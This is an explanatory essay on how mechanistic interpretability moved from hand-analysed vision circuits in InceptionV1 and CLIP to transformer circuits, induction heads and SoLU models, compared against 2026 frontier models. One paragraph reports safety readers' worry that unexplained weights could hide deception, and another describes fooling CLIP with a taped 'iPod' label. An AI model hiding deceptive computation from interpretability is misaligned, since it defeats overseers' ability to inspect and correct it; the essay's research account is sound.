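# Interpretability from small models to frontier models: which people, methods and findings carried forward

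## What could carry forward from small models to large ones

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. The field took its present form between 2020 and 2022, when a small group of researchers worked out by hand how parts of some small networks compute, first in an image classifier and then in language models of one or two layers. From 2023 some of the same people, and many new ones, turned to commercial language models such as Anthropic's Claude, using methods that automate much of the work. The early researchers had larger models in mind from the start. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, looked in tiny models for patterns "that can subsequently be applied to larger and more complex models". The patterns themselves may have carried over, or mainly the skill of finding them. To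 ask which, we first need to define some terms.

### A vision network

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units, or neurons, in layers. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a neuron as a unit that takes in numbers from several other units and puts out a single number. That number is the neuron's activation. In the simplest case the neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts out zero if the total is negative:

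activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Activity in the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's activation if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the network's outputs. Engineers don't decide what any particular neuron will respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

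The hand analysis began with InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It takes the pixels of a photograph and outputs a score for each of a thousand categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and responds to its pattern wherever it appears.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. For example, in *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the research programme, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves at a different angle, and together they cover the full circle. The term is less precise than this example suggests. Neel Nanda gives much the same definition in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic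 Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* and warns that the idea is "fuzzy and non-rigorous".

A circuit is a set of features, with the weights that connect them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Strong positive weights connect it to wheel features in the lower part of the image patch it covers and to window features in the upper part. These features, the car neuron and the weights between them make up a circuit, and a person who knows what the earlier features are can read the computation off the weights.

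This is not possible for many neurons, because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example, which Olah and his co-authors label 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the three share some subtle property, they generated images that strongly activate the neuron. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing features as overlapping directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that superposition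 remains a hypothesis for large language models.

### A transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it, so that after, say, twelve layers (and leaving aside a rescaling step) the stream is a plain sum:

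h₁₂ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention₁₂ + MLP₁₂)

Here h₀ is the starting vector for the token. A final step turns the sum into a score for every possible next token. With no layers, the model could use only the current token, so it could predict little beyond pairs like "Barack Obama".

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes scores for that token and every earlier one, then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. It blends the tokens' vectors in these proportions, multiplies the result by a fixed matrix and adds it to the stream. In this way, a head might add information about the name "Anna" to the vector of a later "she". Elhage and his co-authors stressed that which tokens a head moves information from is determined separately from what information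 it moves, so researchers can study the two as different matrices.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers hold the neurons. They work on one token at a time, much like the neurons of a vision network, and each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, a hundred times more neurons have written to the stream than it has dimensions, a difficulty that InceptionV1 did not pose. The axes of the stream also have no special status, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behaviour. A feature in the residual stream is therefore usually a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all the stream's numbers rather than any single one.

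The definition of a circuit broadened too. Olah and colleagues treated features as the parts of a circuit. Barez and colleagues also include whole attention heads and MLP layers, with edges that represent the flow of information, because much of the language-model literature uses the word that way. Circuits reported in two papers six years apart can therefore be described at quite different levels of detail, so the shared term is weak evidence that a finding has carried over.

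### Scale

InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to examine one at a time. Researchers did much of the next round of work on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Riemenschneider (2024) reports that it has 124 million parameters, the numbers set during training, and McCormick (2025) reports that it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, so at the usual four neurons per dimension in each layer, it has 36,864 neurons in total.

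Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their strongest models, so the best current comparison is an open model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Its model card lists 93 layers with 96 attention heads each. In all but one of those layers, the MLP is divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, gives 896 such experts per layer plus two that every token uses, each with 3,072 hidden units. That makes about 254 million neurons, of which about five million are used for a given token.

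| Model | Neurons | Attention heads | Time to spend ten minutes on every neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 (2014) | about 10,000 | none | 10 working months |
| GPT-2 small (2019) | 36,864 | 144 | 3 working years |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | about 254 million | 8,928 | 21,000 working years |

The last column assumes a working year of 2,000 hours. Ten minutes is far less than the early researchers spent on each neuron they studied closely, but even at that rate, studying Kimi K3 their way would take too long, at least for people.

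Current models also differ from the early ones in design. The plain sum above does not quite describe DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it keeps several parallel copies of the residual stream. Each layer reads a weighted blend of the copies and writes its output back to all of them, and a small matrix mixes the copies between layers. The weights in these steps depend on the text that the model is processing. It follows that a layer's input is still a sum of everything the earlier layers wrote, but each contribution is multiplied by a factor that changes from token to token. Elhage and colleagues had shown that multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives a fixed connection between the two. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro that connection is multiplied by the changing factor, so the 2021 result holds in an amended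 form.

### Four things that might have carried forward

It helps to separate people, code, research habits and findings, because each can travel without the others.

People are the easiest to trace. Only one of *Zoom In*'s six authors, who were all at OpenAI, is also among the 25 authors of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Anthropic published 21 months later. That author is Chris Olah. But the author lists understate the connection, because four more of the later paper's authors, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Amanda Askell and Sam McCandlish, are thanked in the acknowledgements of *Zoom In*.

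Code here includes the software for running a model while recording or altering its activations, along with trained networks and datasets that other groups can download. It can also be carried from large models back to small ones. After Anthropic traced circuits in its own production models, the interpretability company Goodfire tried the technique on GPT-2 small. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes training a 589,824-feature replacement for the model's MLP layers, with 16 features for each original neuron.

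Research habits could carry forward because they do not depend on any particular result. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that their curve neurons respond to curves, including tests on artificial images and a version of the circuit rebuilt with every weight set by hand. They noted that none of these kinds of evidence applies only to curves. They also held that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights, so a claim about a circuit can be shown to be false.

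Findings about what networks contain or compute vary in generality. The finding that neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces applies to one trained network, and it cannot carry forward because no other network has that neuron. More general claims could carry forward, such as the claim that vision networks tend to develop curve detectors or that features correspond to directions. Olah and his co-authors gave the name universality to the idea that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. In 2020 they had seen curve detectors in four vision architectures, and they described this evidence as anecdotal. If universality were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Five years later, *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) still said only that universality, if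 true, may allow knowledge to pass from toy models to the largest ones. Without universality, findings would not carry forward, even if people, code and habits did.

### Three tests

A citation in an introduction is poor evidence that later work used earlier work. Better evidence is software that runs the earlier code, a procedure that includes the earlier method as a step, or an experiment whose design makes sense only if the earlier finding is true.

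Whether the later work could have been done without an item is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because it concerns something that did not happen, but the field's history offers some evidence. Researchers outside the circuits group had been studying the insides of networks for years. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2014 that found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier, and work from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking quotation marks and brackets in an older type of language network. They also trace sparse autoencoders, the main tool for extracting features from large models since 2023, to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, many specialists in natural language processing at first criticised the newer group for "rediscovering" methods they already had. An item with a ready substitute was less necessary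 than its frequent use would suggest. But an idea can be in the literature for decades before anyone applies it to a new object, so an older precedent does not settle the question.

Code and habits hold up in larger models if the tool or procedure still gives usable answers when checked there. A finding holds up if the claim is still true there. A negative result is hard to interpret, because the claim may have been false all along, true only of small models, or true of both while the method is too weak to show it in the larger one. A positive result is also limited, since a circuit that researchers recover may be only one of several mechanisms behind the same behaviour.

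A hypothetical example shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose that in 2021 a researcher collects the sentences that most activate one neuron in a two-layer language model. Every sentence contains a year, such as 1914 or 1968. The researcher guesses that the neuron represents dates and checks the guess with activation patching, which replaces the neuron's activation on one sentence with its activation on another. The model stops predicting dates. The researcher publishes the code for the procedure, along with the claim that language models keep track of dates in a single neuron.

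Four years later, a second group runs the same procedure on a model a thousand times larger, and no single neuron passes. The group then retests the small model on a wider set of sentences and finds that the neuron is just as active on prices and house numbers. It responds to any four-digit number, and the first set of sentences happened to contain none except years, so the claim was false even for the small model.

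The claim passes the first test, because the second group started from it. It does badly on the second, since almost any other published claim would have worked as a starting point, and it fails the third. The procedure does much better. The second group used it, it exposed the error once it was run on better sentences, and it gave a clear answer in the larger model. How necessary it was depends on whether other laboratories were already swapping activations by then. If the first researcher had joined the second group, it would also be hard to tell whether the group had learned the practice from the researcher or from the code.

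A real case from biology, which Olah and colleagues cite with their own work in mind, partly resembles the invented one. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Biologists still accept that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. His third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues deliberately stated their own claims about features, circuits and universality in strong form, and allowed that one of them might also prove badly wrong. Unlike in the invented case, most of Schwann's findings lasted, along with the microscope.

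## Reading circuits in the vision model InceptionV1, 2018 to 2021

In 2018 Chris Olah began trying to explain individual neurons in InceptionV1 by their input weights. Gabriel Goh and then Nick Cammarata extended the work, and InceptionV1 became the main subject of OpenAI's Clarity team, the interpretability group that Olah led until December 2020. From March 2020 the team published its results as a series of short articles in Distill, an online journal that Olah had co-founded.

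Olah (2020), in the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, described the aim as reverse engineering in two steps, first understanding every neuron and then the weights that connect them. The neurons come first because a weight means little until we know what the neurons at both ends respond to. Researchers had often inspected the weights of a network's first layer, where the inputs are the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Olah explained in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that they almost never did so for later layers because they did not know what the inputs and outputs there represented.

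### Feature visualisation

The team's usual starting point was to generate a picture that strongly excites the neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace the core idea to 2009. The procedure begins with an image of random noise. A computer calculates how the neuron's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

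new image = old image + step size × ∇activation

Here ∇activation lists how sensitive the activation is to each colour value of each pixel. Training uses the same calculus but changes the weights instead of the images. Every pattern in the final picture is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph that excites a neuron also contains many things that have no effect on it.

Optimising an image to excite a neuron, without constraints, mostly produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but never occurs in real photographs. One remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes survive. Another is to penalise fine detail, though this also removes real edges. A third is to have a second network supply natural-looking images, but then it is unclear which details come from the model under study.

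A clear feature visualization can still be misleading. For one neuron in layer 4a, the method produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, penalizing similarity between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture instead. Photographs that activated the neuron were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

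The code for this work became an open library, Lucid. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared these pictures to variable names in a computer program. They are suggestive labels that also carry some causal evidence, but he did not regard them as decisive.

### Ten curve neurons

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is entirely about ten neurons in layer 3b. The team chose curves because most researchers already accepted that early layers detect edges, and a curve is a modest step beyond an edge. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

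Feature visualisation always produced curves for these neurons, even when the images were penalised for resembling one another. The researchers then turned to photographs, concentrating on neuron 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases. They sampled images from the whole range of activations, because the strongest examples alone would hide any second function that appears at weak activations. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualisation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or at a slightly wrong angle. Images with activations around zero mostly contained straight lines or no arcs. The most negative values, measured before the neuron's cut-off at zero, came from curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred angle.

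Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379, which gave that neuron's contribution. Pictures of these contributions showed the curves in the images, such as the rim of a clock.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. Strong activations matched his labels well. Weak activations are far more common, and many of them came from images in which he had seen no curve. The contribution pictures revealed faint curves in many of these images, and he reported that after hundreds of images he could no longer tell subtle curves from afterimages. When he and his coauthors weighted activations by size as well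 as frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. They may be right, but that is a lot to explain that way. We can't confirm it from the contribution pictures, because they show what the earlier neurons responded to, and those neurons could be misfiring too.

The next tool, the tuning curve, comes from neuroscience and plots a neuron's response as one property of the input varies. Rotating photographs that excited one curve neuron made its response rise and fall in a smooth bump, and as it faded, the neuron for the next angle responded more strongly. Drawing curves from scratch made it possible to vary angle and radius separately. Some simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, while colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles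 produced a weaker response, which grew as they were rounded into arcs. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations.

The ten neurons' preferred angles leave two large gaps in the circle, which neurons that respond to curves at two angles help to fill. Four years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers and found more curve features in the gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) recovered all the angles as one connected region, using a dictionary whose entries work together in blocks. On that account, the curve family is real, but its unit is a continuous representation rather than the individual neuron, and the ten neurons are slices of it.

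### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

Layer 3b builds its curve detectors mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. The connection between an early curve neuron and a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when the two neurons prefer similar angles, the positive weights trace the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore fires when earlier neurons detect short pieces of curve in the right places along an arc. When the two prefer opposite angles, the weights along the arc are negative. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the later neuron's preferred angle, a symmetry the team called equivariance. The grids are slightly simplified, because the network computes each connection in two steps with a cut-off at zero between them, and the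 team multiplied the steps together and ignored the cut-off.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traced how earlier layers build the curve detectors. Edge detectors combine into rough lines, those into lines and early curves, and those into the full curve detectors. The team tested this account by building the circuit themselves. Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network with hundreds of neurons over five layers. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the series in his Alignment Newsletter in 2021, put the size at around 50,000 parameters and noted that the team had set the weights from their explanation, without looking at the originals.

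The hand-made neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and angles. Unlike the trained neurons, they were not robust to colours and textures, so the explanation left out whatever provides that robustness. The test shows that the algorithm the team described is enough to detect curves. It is weaker evidence that the trained network does nothing else, and the team said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. If they had badly misread the network, the hand-made neurons would probably not have responded to curves, and few interpretability results of the time had been tested this strictly.

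### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Before the curve articles appeared, Olah and his co-authors had made three general claims about neural networks, using curve detectors as their lead example.

**Features.** They claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that a feature corresponds to a direction, often just a single neuron, and that people can study features rigorously. Apart from curves, their main examples were a neuron for dogs' heads in any pose and a family of neurons the team had not expected. These neurons fire when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which seems to help the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* is a separate article about this family and also uses tuning curves.

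Olah said in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. But *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, the team's own survey, acknowledged that many neurons had received only a few minutes of attention and that many of its neuron families were "categories of convenience". Olah also said that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features, so it was not clear that every network has them.

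The second claim was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously. The most elaborate example concerned dogs' heads. Over three layers, one set of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. A neuron for a head also excites a neuron for a head with a neck only on the side where the head belongs. This surprised the researchers, because the network could have detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. When the team edited the network to remove the neuron for right-facing heads and necks, it misclassified animals that faced right.

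**Universality.** The third claim was that features and circuits recur across models. Besides curve detectors, Olah and his colleagues had seen high-low frequency detectors in the same four architectures, and had found similar low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places rather than objects. All this evidence concerned simple features, which they knew might not be typical. They had not yet shown that circuits recur, which would have required finding matching features in several layers of several models and comparing the weights between them. In the 2021 interview, Olah nevertheless said that the same circuits form even in networks with different architectures and training data. Shah's review that year still called universality the most speculative of the claims and found no direct support for it.

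### Cars among the dogs

One circuit in the essay did not match the idea that each feature has its own neuron. Layer 4c contains the car neuron described earlier. Olah and his co-authors expected the next layer to contain another pure car detector, but they found the car feature spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to respond to other things, especially dogs.

They read this as evidence that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". The network could separate cars from dogs, since it had a pure car neuron, but it mixed the car feature into dog neurons a layer later. They called the phenomenon superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. Photographs seldom show a car and a dog together, so later layers should be able to determine which of the two activated the neuron. They also argued that a layer of n neurons has room for only n directions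 at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. The essay bases this account on the weights of one circuit and does not measure how well later layers separate the two features. Researchers revisited this interpretation in 2026.

In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the cat neuron, 4e:55, as responding to cats, foxes and cars. By 2020 the description no longer included foxes but did include cat legs, which shows how much such descriptions depend on how people interpret a handful of images. The three had already concluded in 2017 that neurons might not be the right unit of analysis, and that they had "almost no clue" how to choose better directions. In 2020 the team hoped either to train networks without neurons like 4e:55 or to "unfold" an existing network so that each feature had its own unit. Researchers later tried something close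 to the second approach with sparse autoencoders.

### Multimodal neurons

Early in 2021 the team tried its methods on CLIP, a newer model that OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported neurons that respond to the same idea in different forms. The best known responds to a spider, to the written word "spider" and to Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing. Another responds to the colour yellow, to the word "yellow" and, according to Olah, to the words "lemon" and "banana". Neuroscientists had already found comparable cells in people, including one that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

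The methods carried over to CLIP with little change. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, feature visualisation and dataset images were enough to make sense of most neurons in the version of CLIP the team studied. Cammarata again labelled images by hand, this time more than 1,500. Some findings carried over too. Olah reported that CLIP's early layers contained many of the same features as other vision models, but its last layers were unlike anything the team had seen.

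CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but the team found no San Francisco neuron and no obvious way to build the concept from simpler ones such as "California" and "city". They guessed that the model's activations encoded the information as a direction or some more complicated shape.

After the discovery that CLIP responds to text in images, Alec Radford, who developed the model, suggested that written words might fool it, and Chelsea Voss confirmed this by experiment. CLIP classified an apple as an iPod with near certainty when a piece of paper with the word "iPod" was taped to it. Shah cautioned against concluding that CLIP "thinks" it sees an iPod, since the test forced it to choose one short caption. Better-worded captions reduced the errors considerably. The attack shows that text strongly influences CLIP's answers, but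 it is a poor measure of everything the model represents about the image.

### Working habits

These projects established methods that did not depend on images. The most distinctive was close study of single units. At first, ten neurons seemed too narrow a subject for a paper, but by the end Cammarata and his co-authors thought a complete account would fill a book. Another method was to accept qualitative evidence when several independent kinds agreed. Shah wrote that the first three kinds usually convinced him, and the researchers then presented three more.

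Readers of the articles could inspect much of this evidence themselves. In *Curve Detectors*, readers can click to switch a grid of photographs between the raw images and the parts that excited the neuron, and the team provided notebooks for reproducing figures. OpenAI also ran Microscope, a website where anyone could look up a neuron and see its visualisations. Everyone could study the same network, so readers who doubted a description of a neuron could check that neuron.

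The researchers also made claims narrow enough to be refuted. Distill invited critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. The project's open chat channel grew from over 300 members in 2020 to over 600 by January 2021.

### Objections and answers

Many researchers doubted that single neurons were worth this attention. Some papers held that image networks rely mostly on texture. Google DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons, measured how much worse a network became at classifying images, and found that neurons with clear meanings mattered no more than confusing ones. The Clarity team deleted the right-facing dog neuron to answer the narrower question of which images the network would then get wrong. The two results are compatible because a neuron can matter a great deal for a few images and hardly affect average accuracy.

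Others thought the work too qualitative to count as science. Olah and his co-authors replied that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. They wrote that microscopes had languished for around fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one. They argued that interpretability should be judged as a natural science, by whether its claims about a network are true, rather than by benchmarks or by how useful people find its explanations.

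When *Zoom In* came out, readers concerned with AI safety worried that researchers might explain 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% concealed something dangerous, such as deception. One reply was that a network was unlikely to hide anything so important by accident, but another reader thought it might, since networks are known to rely on patterns that people cannot see. Someone else proposed rebuilding only the part of a network that people understand and measuring how much performance drops. The team was far from being able to run this test on all of InceptionV1. In the 2021 interview, Olah conceded that full understanding might be unachievable. He would then settle for understanding particular aspects of a model, such as whether it is being manipulative, or, failing that, for catching some problems some of the time.

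Olah called scale the main downside of the approach. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models of 2021 had hundreds of billions. He gave several reasons for optimism. Larger models might be easier to read in some respects, people might put in enormous amounts of labour if the stakes were high enough, and well-understood small circuits might help researchers study larger structures. Recurring patterns could also reduce the work. Shah estimated that one such pattern, equivariance, cut the amount to explain about curves by a factor of about 50, because one explanation covered every angle. But sentences cannot be rotated as curves can, and Shah asked whether equivariance was common in neural networks generally or specific to vision.

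## From images to small transformers, 2021 to 2022

In 2021 the circuits work moved from images to text. Olah and several former OpenAI colleagues, by then at Anthropic, started a second series of web articles, the Transformer Circuits thread. A forum post about the first article, *transformer circuits*, quotes the thread on whether anyone can turn language models into readable programs: "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread, we're going to try."

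The vision team had worked out what neurons responded to before interpreting the weights between them. The Anthropic group could not do the same, because it could make little sense of the neurons in language models. Nelson Elhage therefore trained small transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers. In these models, every chain of weights starts and ends at tokens, which people can already read.

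### Models with no layers and one layer

A model with no layers consists of an embedding matrix E, which turns the current token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix U, which turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. The product UE has one number for each pair of tokens, which roughly reflects how often the second follows the first.

One attention layer adds a term for each head. Because the residual stream is a sum, Elhage and colleagues could multiply the matrices out and write the score of a possible next token c, when the current token is b, as

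score(c) = UE[c, b] + Σ over heads Σ over tokens a up to b: attention(b, a) × copy[c, a]

Here copy[c, a] comes from a fixed table that the group called the OV (output-value) circuit, which gives how much attending to token a changes the score of c. A second table, the QK (query-key) circuit, gives a score for each pair of b and a, and the head converts these scores into the proportions attention(b, a). If researchers record the attention proportions on one run and hold them fixed on the next, the model's output becomes a linear function of its input tokens.

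Together the tables describe patterns of three tokens, such as "keep … in" followed by "mind". They also explain why a head that raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the mistaken "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK table connects "keep" with "in" and "at", and the OV table connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay", but neither table connects "in" or "at" with the word that should follow. The group often found such errors in the weights.

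In the one-layer model the group examined most closely, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied: attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database whose contents nobody can hold in their head.

### Two layers and the induction head

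With a second layer, a head can use what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. The two-layer model that the group analyzed used this mainly to continue repeated sequences. Given the text "green lamp seven green", for example, the model uses two heads to predict "lamp", the word that followed "green" the first time.

A head in the first layer attends mostly to the previous token and adds a record of it to the current token's vector, so the vector for "lamp" also contains the information that "green" came before it. At the last "green", a head in the second layer compares the current token with these records, and only the record at "lamp" matches. The scores below are invented for illustration.

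| Position | Token | Record from the first-layer head | Score at the last "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | none | 0 |
| 2 | lamp | preceded by "green" | 5 |
| 3 | seven | preceded by "lamp" | 0 |
| 4 | green | preceded by "seven" | 0 |

The head converts the scores into proportions, so "lamp" gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 98% of the attention. The head's OV circuit then copies "lamp" and raises its score as the next token. This second-layer head is the induction head. It needs an earlier layer because heads in the first layer compare only the tokens themselves, and "lamp" alone carries no information about what came before it.

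The copying heads in one-layer models repeat a token wherever it is generally plausible. An induction head uses what followed the token earlier in the same text, so it should work even on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this with random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. The vision team had similarly tested its curve neurons on drawn curves, and in both cases the artificial input removed other explanations.

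They also checked the weights. If the account is right, the QK circuit should match tokens with themselves and the OV circuit should copy them. The group roughly measured both by the share of a matrix's eigenvalues that are positive. Every induction head scored near the maximum on both. They warned that a matrix can pass this test without copying every token.

Olah later reported that a bug in the group's software had distorted the diagram of which heads feed which. The corrected diagram kept the link to the previous-token head but showed more connections. Two induction heads also used output from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

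Olah is the only author the paper shares with *Zoom In*. According to its statement of contributions, he discovered induction heads and developed the framework's foundational ideas. Much of what Anthropic's language model research took from vision research at this stage came through him.

### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it by comparing the loss, a penalty for poor predictions, at the 50th and 500th tokens.

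"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) examined 34 transformers at many points in training. Some were small models of one to six layers, with and without MLP layers, and others had from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The gap between the loss at the 50th token and the lower loss at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Before the change, the typical probability given to the correct token was at most 1.16 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th, and afterwards it was about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump.

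Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning might have appeared together because of a common cause, so the researchers altered some models to test the link. The change let a head compare the current token with a blend of each earlier token and the one before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then showed the jump they had otherwise lacked, and two-layer models showed it earlier. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from the small models. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

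Olsson and colleagues did not test the removal of every attention head in the large models. By their estimate, the computation required grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times the computation. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model's training, against 200 for each small one, so changes could more easily appear to coincide by chance. They raised another explanation that their data could not rule out. The abrupt change might be the point at which a model first learns to combine layers. Induction heads would then appear alongside other mechanisms, and a large model has room for more of those.

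| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the definition of an induction head also attended to the matching word in a translation. Another was tested on an invented labelling task, where a month and an animal meant 0, a month and a fruit meant 1, and so on, and it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These are hand-picked examples, and the translation head scored only 0.20 on the test for copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally.

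The meaning of "induction head" had also changed. In the two-layer model, the researchers could trace induction heads through the weights. They could not do that in models with MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. In GPT-2 they saw signs of another mechanism with the same result, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after that copy. An induction head reported in a large model may therefore use a different circuit to produce the same behaviour.

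After the jump, in-context learning scores were nearly the same for a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. The large model gained most of its advantage in the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins. The score therefore probably misses much of what people usually mean by in-context learning, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. Other researchers have since tested the claim about large models more directly.

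### Neurons that resisted reading

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the methods from vision worked badly on them. Feature visualisation does not transfer directly because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed slightly. The researchers could still read the passages that most activated a neuron, but often found no common theme. They had expected clearer themes because an MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, and information can bypass the layer through the stream, so there seemed to be less reason for neurons to combine unrelated features.

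Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to build a model that would be easier to read. They replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers with one that makes neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's values into proportions that add up to one, and the layer multiplies each value by its proportion. When one neuron holds the whole total, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), the result stays about the same. The same total spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This should encourage the network to give each feature its own neuron.

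On its own, the change made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, a rescaling step, after the activation function recovered the lost performance. In a blind test, some of the researchers spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which type of model it came from. They marked the neuron as interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, the change raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In a model with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers did not know why, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent ideas too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

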